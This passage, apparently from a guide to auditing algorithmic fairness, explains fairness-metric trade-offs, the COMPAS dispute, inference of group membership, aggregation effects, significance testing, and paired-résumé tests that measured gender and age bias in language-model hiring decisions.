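Chouldechova (2017) published this equation in a slightly different form in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With precision and the true positive rate both at 80%, the professional group's false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 80% = 20%, and the routine group's is 0.67 × 0.25 × 80% = 13%. The routine group also can't have 80% precision and a 20% false positive rate, because the 120 unqualified people selected would have to come with 480 qualified ones, and the group has only 400.

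Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, a score can't be calibrated within each group and also have the same average in both groups among qualified people and among unqualified people. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

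Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. When error rates are equal, the difference in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (true positive rate − false positive rate), here 10 points × 0.6 = 6 points. The difference disappears only if base rates are equal or if unqualified people are as likely to be selected as qualified ones.

Other exceptions are narrower:

- A system that never selects an unqualified person has a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it can have equal true positive rates as well. The smaller training scheme in the section on ethics managed this with base rates of 60% and 30%.
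- A designer can sometimes keep a score calibrated and separately equalise the error rates of the decisions that use it, according to research that Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, cite.
- *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that equal error rates and equal precision can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. This is more plausible for tax compliance than for parental occupation.

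Elzayn and Goldin examine how much the conflict matters when small gaps are tolerable. They show that if a score is right on average for the whole population, its gaps in calibration and in average scores, suitably weighted, always add up to a "total unfairness budget". This budget equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the qualified and its share of the unqualified.

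Treating selection and rejection as a two-valued score gives the training programme a budget of 0.0170 before the adjustment, with 78% from imbalance in errors and the rest from miscalibration. After the adjustment, the budget is 0.0161, all from miscalibration. The adjustment therefore mostly moved the unfairness from one indicator to the other. The budget fell slightly because the programme became more accurate, making 400 errors instead of 430. Only better prediction can shrink the budget while base rates stay the same. However, opposite gaps can cancel out in this sum and still hurt people.

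Adding more indicators doesn't guarantee fairness. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that however many criteria a system satisfies, it will violate some other one as long as the groups' data differ. Their standard is extremely strict, since it counts any statistical difference between the groups, including ones nobody would care about. But the theorem is still a good reason not to call a system "certified fair" just because it passed a list of tests.

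### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, software that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Reporters compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. In these figures from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a "positive" is a score of 5 or more, so it counts against the defendant:

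| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest) | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51% | 966 of 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| Reoffenders scored as low risk | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, since those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a higher-risk score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups, as the similar precision shows. Critics also called the cut-off too low, but the false positive rate was three times as high for Black defendants even when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and that the imbalance in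 errors persisted across cut-offs.

Her equation shows how much of the gap was unavoidable. If COMPAS had flagged 72% of white reoffenders with a precision of 63%, matching its results for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. To equalise false positive rates while holding precision at 59%, COMPAS would have had to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

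Both sides had a point and mostly disagreed about which number mattered. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error in the newsroom's two-year datasets, so the exact figures deserve some caution. A more basic problem is that an arrest is not the same as an offence. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, both the error rates and the calibration are wrong.

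COMPAS did much worse on calibration by gender. Among defendants rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### Choosing an indicator

To choose an indicator for most systems, it is enough to ask which error hurts whom, whether anyone can observe the true outcome, and whether the recorded outcome is itself biased. Published guides can be more elaborate; *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) has a flowchart with twelve criteria.

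| Situation | Main indicator |
|---|---|
| The main harm is wrongly refusing someone a benefit | True positive rate gap |
| The main harm is wrongly accusing or detaining someone | False positive rate gap |
| A professional reads the score and decides | Calibration by group |
| Nobody learns what happened to rejected people | Impact ratio and selection rate difference, with calibration among those selected |
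| The recorded truth reflects biased judgements | Impact ratio, with a paired test or a second measure of the truth |

The choice of indicator depends on which error does more harm. In the training programme, rejecting a qualified applicant costs them a chance at a career, while admitting an unqualified one may waste a few months of their time, so the gap in true positive rates matters most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that a screening test that leads to further review should have equal false negative rates across groups, while detention decisions should have equal false positive rates.

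Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's chance of being qualified as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, set by the costs of the errors. If a place costs €7,000 and training a qualified person is worth €10,000, the expected benefit covers the cost for anyone whose chance is at least 7,000 ÷ 10,000 = 70%. With these figures, equalising the error rates would add 90 places costing €630,000 and train 60 more qualified people, worth €600,000, for a net loss of €30,000.

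That calculation is useful but doesn't settle the matter. A public funder might think €30,000 a low price for finding 60 more qualified people from working-class homes. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that costs and benefits can vary between people, and that the wider benefits of a diverse student body can justify different standards for different groups. Their approach also depends on accurate scores, so it is least convincing when a tester has reason to doubt the data.

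*I think this is fair* (2025) asked members of the public to choose fairness measures for a credit model. None of the 26 participants who focused on outcomes chose equal selection rates, a measure experts often use, and only six applied the same measure to every characteristic they cared about. The sample is small and the study covers only credit, but an operator could easily repeat the exercise with its own applicants.

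A real programme would never learn how its 1,150 rejected applicants would have done. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that selection rates don't depend on these missing outcomes. The true positive rate does, so a tester can calculate only a range for it. If between 10% and 40% of rejected applicants were qualified, the true positive rate would lie between 67% and 89% for the professional group and between 50% and 80% for the routine group. These ranges overlap, so a tester can't tell from the records alone which group had the lower rate.

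The tester can narrow the range by assuming that rejected applicants would have done as well as selected ones with the same recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that such an assumption yields a single answer. But the assumption fails if an interviewer noticed something that nobody wrote down. Admitting a small random sample of the people the software would reject is more expensive but much more reliable.

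**Is the label biased?** Suppose each group has 500 qualified applicants, but assessors wrongly recorded 100 of those in the routine group as unqualified. After the adjustment, both groups have a true positive rate of 80% according to the records. If the software selects 20% of the 100 misjudged applicants, as it does of everyone else recorded as unqualified, it selects 340 of the routine group's 500 qualified applicants, or 68%. An indicator calculated from the records would still show no gap between the groups.

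There is some evidence that this happens in hiring. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from an audit study. As with the US health software, the tester needs a second measure, such as later test results or a blind reassessment of a few hundred files.

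## Which groups to compare, and at what level

Every indicator in the previous section requires the tester to know which group each person belongs to. The operator often never asked for this information, or asked and got few answers. Even with complete records, the tester has to decide whether to compare groups within one vacancy, across a company or across all of a vendor's customers, because decisions that look fair at one level can look unfair at another.

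### Asking, linking and guessing

Asking people which group they belong to is usually the most reliable way to find out, and for religion or gender identity it is close to the only way. But many people don't answer, and the options may not suit those who do. The vendor pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games, gave people around the world the US government's racial categories to choose from, so applicants from Delhi and Tokyo would both have had to tick "Asian".

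Linking to official data avoids the problem of low response. In the audit of the Dutch student finance agency, Statistics Netherlands matched students to its own records of their origin and returned only group totals, so the auditors never saw an individual's background. This works best in countries with good population registers. The tester can use only the characteristics the state records, which may include country of birth but not religion or parental occupation.

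Where neither method is possible, testers often infer ethnicity from names and addresses. The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each group, it multiplies the share of people with the person's surname who belong to the group by the share of the group who live in the person's area, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are White, and a district is home to 20 of every 100,000 Black people in the country and 5 of every 100,000 White people. The products are in the ratio 8 to 3, so a person with that surname in that district has an estimated 73% chance of being Black.

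*STRATA* (2025) cites a test of BISG on Florida voters, whose registration records include their self-reported race. BISG misclassified 15.1% of them. It often classified members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White, and it missed 99% of the people in the "other" category.

Such errors usually shrink the measured gap. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive a simple formula for two groups in one area when the tester assigns everyone to their likelier group:

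measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of group A's label that is wrong − share of group B's label that is wrong)

If 20% of the people labelled Black are White and 10% of those labelled White are Black, a true gap of 15 points is measured as 10.5. This calculation assumes that people of the same race in the same area get the same treatment whatever their name, which is doubtful when a language model reads the name on a CV. If the model marks down distinctively Black names, the Black people BISG labels correctly are those the model treats worst, and the measured gap could be larger than the true gap.

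Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found that errors in estimating race can shrink or inflate measured gaps in car insurance premiums, because the errors vary with an area's racial mix and economic conditions. Research cited in *STRATA* found that such errors biased the measured gap in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%.

When a tester has to infer people's groups, keeping the probabilities helps more than assigning each person to one group. In the Florida data, assigning each voter to the likeliest race overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Chasalow and colleagues report that averaging the probabilities understated both shares, by 1.4 and 0.8 points. The tester should also ask a few hundred people directly which group they belong to and check the method against their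 answers.

BISG needs tables of surnames by group, which rarely exist outside the United States. Chasalow and colleagues replace these tables with lists of typical names, which a language model can write, and combine the lists with data on where groups live. They tested this method on Lebanese religious sects as well as American voters. A list alone is a poor guide to a person's group. For example, their list of Asian surnames included Lee, but most Florida voters with that surname are White or Black.

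### Questions about class, culture and gender

Britain's Social Mobility Commission recommends one main question on social position: what was the occupation of your main household earner when you were about 14? Most people can answer it, and it works for applicants of any age and from any country. It describes the home someone came from rather than their current job, so a solicitor whose father drove a bus counts as working-class by origin.

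The Commission also suggests asking whether the person was eligible for free school meals. This identifies poverty more directly, but only for people who went to school in Britain after 1980, and many children from poor families never qualified. The wording of the question also matters, because English state schools have offered free meals to every infant since 2014, whatever the family's income.

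No single question measures culture, so it makes sense to choose questions based on how the system could disadvantage someone. For speech software, the tester should ask which languages and dialects people speak at home and allow more than one answer. For a model that marks down foreign qualifications, the tester should ask where applicants studied. If a scheduling tool penalises people who can't work on Fridays or Saturdays, the tester needs to ask about religious practice as well as affiliation. Migration questions usually cover where a person and their parents were born, which leaves out migrants' grandchildren, who may still have recognisably foreign names.

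For gender, a form can offer "woman", "man", "non-binary" and a box for other answers, with a separate question on whether this differs from the person's sex registered at birth. The second question is easy to misread. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, an unexpectedly high share of people who spoke English poorly appeared to be transgender, and the statistics office later downgraded the status of the figures. When a group makes up well under 1% of the population, mistaken answers from a small share of everyone else can outnumber the real cases.

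Small groups are a problem even when everyone understands the form. In the pymetrics data, 0.07% of applicants chose "other" as their gender, or fewer than two people per position. Selection rates are unreliable for groups that small. A paired test works better here because the tester can write as many cases as needed.

### Privacy and missing answers

People have good reasons not to say which group they belong to. The Dutch tax office used parents' nationality against them, and applicants can't see how their answers will be used. But an operator that doesn't collect this information can't detect gaps between groups, and it may prefer not to find them.

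US credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but generally also forbids them to ask about race, except for mortgages, where they must ask. Regulators therefore relied on inferred race in a series of cases against car lenders that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether such guesses could justify the penalties. The EU's AI Act now lets operators use sensitive data to find bias, under strict conditions, but it doesn't require people to provide that data.

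A reasonable compromise is for a separate body to hold the answers and give the operator only totals. It would normally withhold totals for very small groups, since those totals could identify people. The withheld groups are often the intersectional ones a tester most wants to see.

Missing answers can reverse a result. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and only 200 men and 200 women state their gender. The software selects 100 of those men and 80 of those women, an impact ratio of 0.80. It also selects 270 of the 600 who didn't answer. If half of those 600 are women, all of the following are possible:

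| Selection rate among people who didn't answer | All men | All women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 50%, women 40% | 50% | 40% | Ratio of 0.80 against women |
| Men 55%, women 35% | 53% | 37% | Ratio of 0.70 against women |
| Men 35%, women 55% | 41% | 49% | Ratio of 0.84 against men |

A common check compares the selection rate of people who answered with that of people who didn't. Here both rates are 45%, so the check would reveal no problem in any of the three cases. The remedy is to get more answers, for example by asking after the decision, when nobody can suspect that the answer will affect it.

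### One job or the whole company

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

An auditor who combines the results for these two jobs will find perfect equality, although each job fails the four-fifths rule. If the first job is in engineering and the second in reception, the software is reproducing an old gender divide. Opposite gaps can also cancel out across groups of people, as they did in a résumé experiment published in PNAS.

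Combining data from different groups can create a gap as well as hide one. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. Most of the gap disappeared within individual departments, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Only four of 85 departments had a significant gap against women, and six had one against men. These figures showed no significant bias against women in most departments' admissions decisions, but they did not rule out bias in how the university divided places among departments.

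The main comparison should therefore cover decisions made by one model, with one threshold, for one kind of job. The company-wide figure is still worth reporting because it can reveal that the jobs women apply for have fewer openings.

### What one vendor's records show

The best evidence on aggregation comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 and turned down 41.8% of applications on average. Positions averaged about 2,400 applications each, so a person was unlikely to look at the ones the software turned down.

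The researchers tested a position for adverse impact (a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap) only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race. The 10.6% figure for Black applicants is therefore 82 of the 772 testable positions, not of all 1,746.

| Group | Recommended, all positions | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
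| Asian | 53.3% | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Women | 55.1% | 17 (1.8%) | 0.6% |
| Men | 55.7% | 1 (0.1%) | 0.02% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 56 (8.5%) | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 71 (9.7%) | 35.4% |

For Black applicants, the last column is much larger than the one before it because the affected positions drew many applications. The last column counts applications. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, but that is the share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one affected position was 31%. If the software had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the rate of the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

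Stanford HAI explains the difference between the pooled and separate results with the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. In Smith (2026, *Q&A*), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, calls a similar example roughly the pattern they found. The table suggests a slightly different pattern, in which Black applicants did somewhat worse in general and much worse in some positions, and the average diluted the worst cases. If many positions had strongly favoured Black applicants, more than four would have shown adverse impact on White applicants.

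Grouping positions by occupation hid adverse impact almost as much as pooling all positions did. For computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, yet one in six of those positions had adverse impact. This matters for New York City's audits because the city's example calculation appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

Gender mattered little by itself. The high figures for Black women and Black men follow those for Black applicants generally, but part of the increase comes from the method. The rule compares each group with the most selected one, and when a tester splits people into more groups, the highest rate tends to rise by chance. White women and White men had almost the same selection rate as White applicants as a whole, but their average impact ratios were 0.91 and 0.92, compared with 0.96 for White applicants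 together. Comparing each group with a fixed group, or with everyone outside it, avoids this.

Race is missing from the data for 60% of applicants and gender for 52%, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact, since they couldn't test many positions or count everyone affected. They are probably right about the totals, but complete data could raise or lower the ratio for any one position.

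Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance, so they can't say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They also don't know how the employers used the recommendations. Many applicants were outside the United States, so the four-fifths rule had no legal force for them. The results may not carry over to software that reads CVs, and they can't show what caused the gaps. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and that the employees whose play trained the models were not very diverse. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's questions for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

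### Rejection by every employer

In the same records, the software rejected every application from 10% of the people who applied to four positions and from 4% of those who applied to ten.

To judge these figures, a tester compares them with the rate of rejection everywhere that would be expected if the decisions were independent. The tester calculates this rate by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, then averaging the results across applicants. As a rough illustration, if every position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, about 3% of people would be rejected by all four positions they applied to, and fewer than one in 5,000 by all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rate and found more people rejected everywhere than independence predicts, at every number of applications. The figure for four applications is more reliable because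 it is based on 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure for that group represents about 21 people.

Shared models were part of the reason, since 42 of the 555 models served more than one company, but few people applied to two companies with the same model. A more common reason is probably that pymetrics stored each person's results for 330 days and reused them, so one poor result could count against someone in later applications.

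The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. With a more realistic choice of positions, though, applicants needed to apply for 25 to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

In an earlier experiment used for comparison, 108 large US companies received 83,000 fictitious applications, and the results were close to what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the applications were deliberately made equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ, and careful employers would reject some of the same people even if they had never shared software. Such agreement could explain part of the excess at pymetrics.

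Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, each candidate misses out in a third of all possible rankings, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When they do share one, the candidate ranked second at the first firm gets the job at the other.

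That is a good answer to the claim that shared software raises unemployment, but it does less to settle who ends up unemployed. If the shared algorithm underrates someone, they face the same error at every firm, and again the next time they look for work. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a group can be at greater risk under a shared algorithm if the available algorithms have extreme biases, but note that other assumptions give the opposite result. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when it comes from one source.

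Language models can produce the same effect without a common vendor. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten open models from different companies to choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. One applicant in each pair came in eight versions that differed only in signals of race, gender and age. The researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If the models had decided by independent coin tosses, they would have excluded about 1% of applicants. The raw pretrained models excluded 5.6%, and the finished models excluded 17.3%.

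Most of that increase came from the finished models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers would welcome. The differences between groups are more worrying, because the eight versions had the same qualifications. Exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, and age explains most of the spread. The rate was 20.1% for applicants over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35. The models were fairly small and were given short profiles instead of full CVs, so the exact rates may not apply to the systems recruiters use. But the design is easy to copy, and the results show why a tester should report rejection everywhere for each group as well as in total.

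### How much could be chance

Even a perfectly fair system will produce gaps by luck, especially in small groups. The usual test divides the gap in selection rates by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/a + 1/b)]

Here p is the selection rate of both groups together, and a and b are the numbers of people in them. If there is no real difference, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. With selection rates of 50% and 35%, as in the training programme, the result depends heavily on the number of applicants:

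| People in each group | Impact ratio | z | 95% range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 6.8 | 11 to 19 points |
| 100 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 1 to 29 points |
| 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 | −15 to 45 points |

With 20 people in each group, the data are compatible with a gap three times as large or with a gap in the opposite direction. An operator who reports "no significant difference" therefore has almost no evidence that there is no gap. A tester needs about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

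Very large groups cause the opposite problem. Rates of 50% and 49% with 100,000 people in each group give a z of 4.5, although the ratio is 0.98 and few people would care about the difference. So it makes sense to require both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap before calling a result adverse impact, and to publish the range alongside them.

Measuring each job separately makes the groups smaller, so the two aims conflict. One solution is to compare men and women within each job and then add up the evidence. Suppose a job has 20 male and 20 female applicants, and the software selects 10 men and 7 women. If gender made no difference, it would select 8.5 women on average, so the shortfall is 1.5. Ten such jobs have a total shortfall of 15 women. The standard deviation of that total is about 5, so z is 3.0, although no single job came close to significance. This method, known as the Mantel–Haenszel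 test, avoids the distortion that arises when women apply for more competitive jobs. But gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out, so it's still necessary to check the individual jobs.

### Many tests and small groups

A tester who checks 20 groups with no real gaps has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides that threshold by the number of tests. It makes false alarms rare but misses many real gaps.

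The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which the pymetrics study used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The tester converts each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large by chance, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The tester compares the smallest with 5% × 1/m, the next with 5% × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests, and flags everything up to the last one that falls below its limit. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first four results. Bonferroni's correction would flag only the first.

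At pymetrics, the correction reduced the number of positions found to have adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, and on Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6. Most of the findings for Black applicants remained, but most of those for Hispanic applicants could have been due to chance. The corrected figure is the right one for a public claim about a vendor. The uncorrected list is probably better for deciding which positions to examine next, because missing a gap is much worse than checking a position unnecessarily.

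The number of intersectional groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Three genders, four classes of parental occupation and five home languages make 60 groups, so 1,200 applicants would give an average of 20 people per group. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate the group size below which no result could count as evidence. If the system rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections to show a disadvantage. If it rejects 90%, as many employers do, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. Even a fair system would reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time.

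Ferrara and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for groups where any of the counts falls below 30. It starts by treating every selection rate as equally plausible, updates this with the observed decisions, and draws thousands of plausible rates for the group and for everyone else. The tester reports a gap if the middle 95% of the differences between the two sets of rates excludes zero. For a group with 7 of 20 people selected, the plausible rates run from about 18% to 57%, and the method can't reduce that uncertainty.

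*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) notes that auditing many intersectional groups at once produces gaps that differ in reliability. A ranking by gap size will therefore tend to have the smallest groups at the top. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, for reasons such as a known history of exclusion, and to pool several years of decisions for them if the system hasn't changed.

Testers who can choose their test cases can include enough people from small groups to measure error rates for them. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades* (2018), which made intersectional testing of AI widely known. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of faces contained mostly light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European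 countries. The programs' overall error rates were between 6% and 12%. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The set included 271 darker-skinned women, which gives the 34.7% figure a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 40%, so chance can't explain the gap.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped to between 1.5% and 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Public testing seems to have prompted the named companies to fix the problem, but not the others.

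In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched African and East Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as Eastern European ones, and women more often than men. The differences were much smaller in some of the most accurate programs, and several programs developed in China had low error rates for East Asian faces.

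## Testing a language model for gender bias with paired cases

An operator's records often can't show whether a language model treats women and men alike, because many applicants don't state their gender and no two have had the same career. A paired test avoids both problems because the tester invents the applicants and can make two that differ only in gender. A model can judge thousands of them in a few hours. Researchers have run many such tests on hiring, and some found a preference for men, some a preference for women, and some no preference.

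### From posted résumés to prompts

Economists developed the method to study human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, each under a name typical of either White or Black Americans. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) found a racial gap of 1.6 percentage points using the 83,000 fictitious applications mentioned in the previous section.

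A tester can give a language model the same résumé twice and change only the name, because the model normally keeps no memory of one request when it answers the next. An employer would notice the duplicate, so field researchers have to vary the résumés and send many of them to even out the differences. Testing a model therefore gives a cleaner comparison than a field experiment, but it shows only the model's answer, not what an employer would have done with it.

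### The procedure

1. **Build realistic cases.** Start from adverts and CVs for the jobs the system will handle. Include plenty of borderline applicants, since a model will probably reject a hopeless applicant and accept an outstanding one whatever their names.
2. **Change only the gender signal.** This is usually the first name. Use many names and match them for age, class and ethnicity, because comparing Doris with Liam would also test for age bias. In Spanish or Italian, job titles and adjectives carry gender too, so the tester has to change them as well.
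3. **Add controls.** Elass et al. (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, planned a version in which the model isn't told the applicant's gender. That can show whether a model marks women down or men up. Pairs with two women's names, or two men's, show how often any change of name alters the answer.
4. **Fix the prompt.** Use the employer's own instructions, model version and settings, and keep them the same for every case.
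5. **Vary the order.** If the model compares applicants, show it each pair twice, with the places swapped.
6. **Repeat.** Models choose their words partly at random, to a degree that depends on a setting called temperature. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms from July 2026, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts.
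7. **Compare the answers within each pair**, first for each type of job and then overall.

### Which pairs count

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs and asks each time whether to invite the applicant:

| | Woman invited | Woman rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Man invited** | 480 | 45 |
| **Man rejected** | 25 | 450 |

The model invites 525 men and 505 women, a gap of 2 points. In 930 pairs it gave both applicants the same answer, and those pairs contain no information about which gender it prefers. All the evidence is in the other 70. If gender made no difference, each of those would be as likely to favour the woman as the man, and the split would be close to 35 each. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

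χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which the model invites only the man, and c the number in which it invites only the woman. The example gives 19² ÷ 70 = 5.2. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this gap is significant. The z-test from the previous section treats the 2,000 applications as if they came from unrelated people and gives 0.9, which is not significant.

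A tester should also report how many pairs had different outcomes. If the model favoured the man in 300 of the 1,000 pairs and the woman in another 300, McNemar's test would detect no overall bias towards either gender, even though changing the name would change the outcome in 60% of pairs.

When the model gives marks or salaries, the tester subtracts the woman's figure from the man's in each pair and averages the differences. If women score 0.5 marks lower on average over 400 pairs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error is 4 ÷ √400 = 0.2. The gap is then 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant at the 5% level.

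These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs built on the same advert usually aren't, because anything odd about the advert affects them all. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap 2,000 times from random resamples of whole adverts, and their conclusions didn't change.

### Thirteen models, one prompt

Gao and colleagues ran the largest of these tests for which model-by-model counts appear here. They took about 6,000 entry-level US job postings and wrote eight pairs for each, or 48,048 pairs in all. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer yes or no to a telephone interview. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the likeliest word each time. Six of the 13 models show the range of results:

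| Model | Invited overall | Only the man | Only the woman | Gap in points | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | 91% | 1,750 | 827 | 1.92 for men | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 25% | 1,137 | 3,926 | 5.80 for women | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 57% | 597 | 1,484 | 1.85 for women | 4.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (June 2025) | 45% | 1,873 | 1,886 | None | 7.8% |
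| DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) | 46% | 1,991 | 3,008 | 2.12 for women | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 81% | 1,738 | 1,684 | None | 7.1% |

The other seven models each favoured women by less than a point, and one of these gaps could be due to chance after correction for the number of tests.

Gemini-2.5-flash changed its answer in 7.8% of pairs without favouring either gender. Changing the name probably changes the answer in some borderline cases. In the researchers' separate test for racial bias, where both applicants in a pair had the same gender, the model changed its answer in 8.1% of pairs and favoured Black names only slightly. A tester who measured only the gap between groups would miss that the name still affects the model's answers.

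The size of a gap also depends on how many applicants a model lets through. Claude 3 Haiku's figures work out at roughly 22% of men and 28% of women invited, an impact ratio of 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold. GPT-3.5-turbo invited 91% of applicants, so its ratio was 0.98. Few employers interview even 25% of applicants, so it is more realistic to ask the model for marks and then apply the employer's own selection rate.

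Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, and suggest that newer methods of preference training caused the reversal. That is plausible, but their data include only one model from the older generation.

### Opposite gaps in different jobs

*Automating inequality?*, which researchers at Bocconi University published in PNAS in November 2026, tested language models at two stages of a job application, writing the résumé and assessing the applicant. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or about 60 for each model and occupation. The prompts assigned the applicants' gender at random. Models then scored the applicants and suggested salaries. This design separated the effect of the résumés' wording from the effect of the later assessment.

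After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender from the wording 81% of the time. Hiding the name from a screening model may therefore achieve little if another model wrote the CV. Giving the writing model more detail about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the text but didn't remove every difference in assessment.

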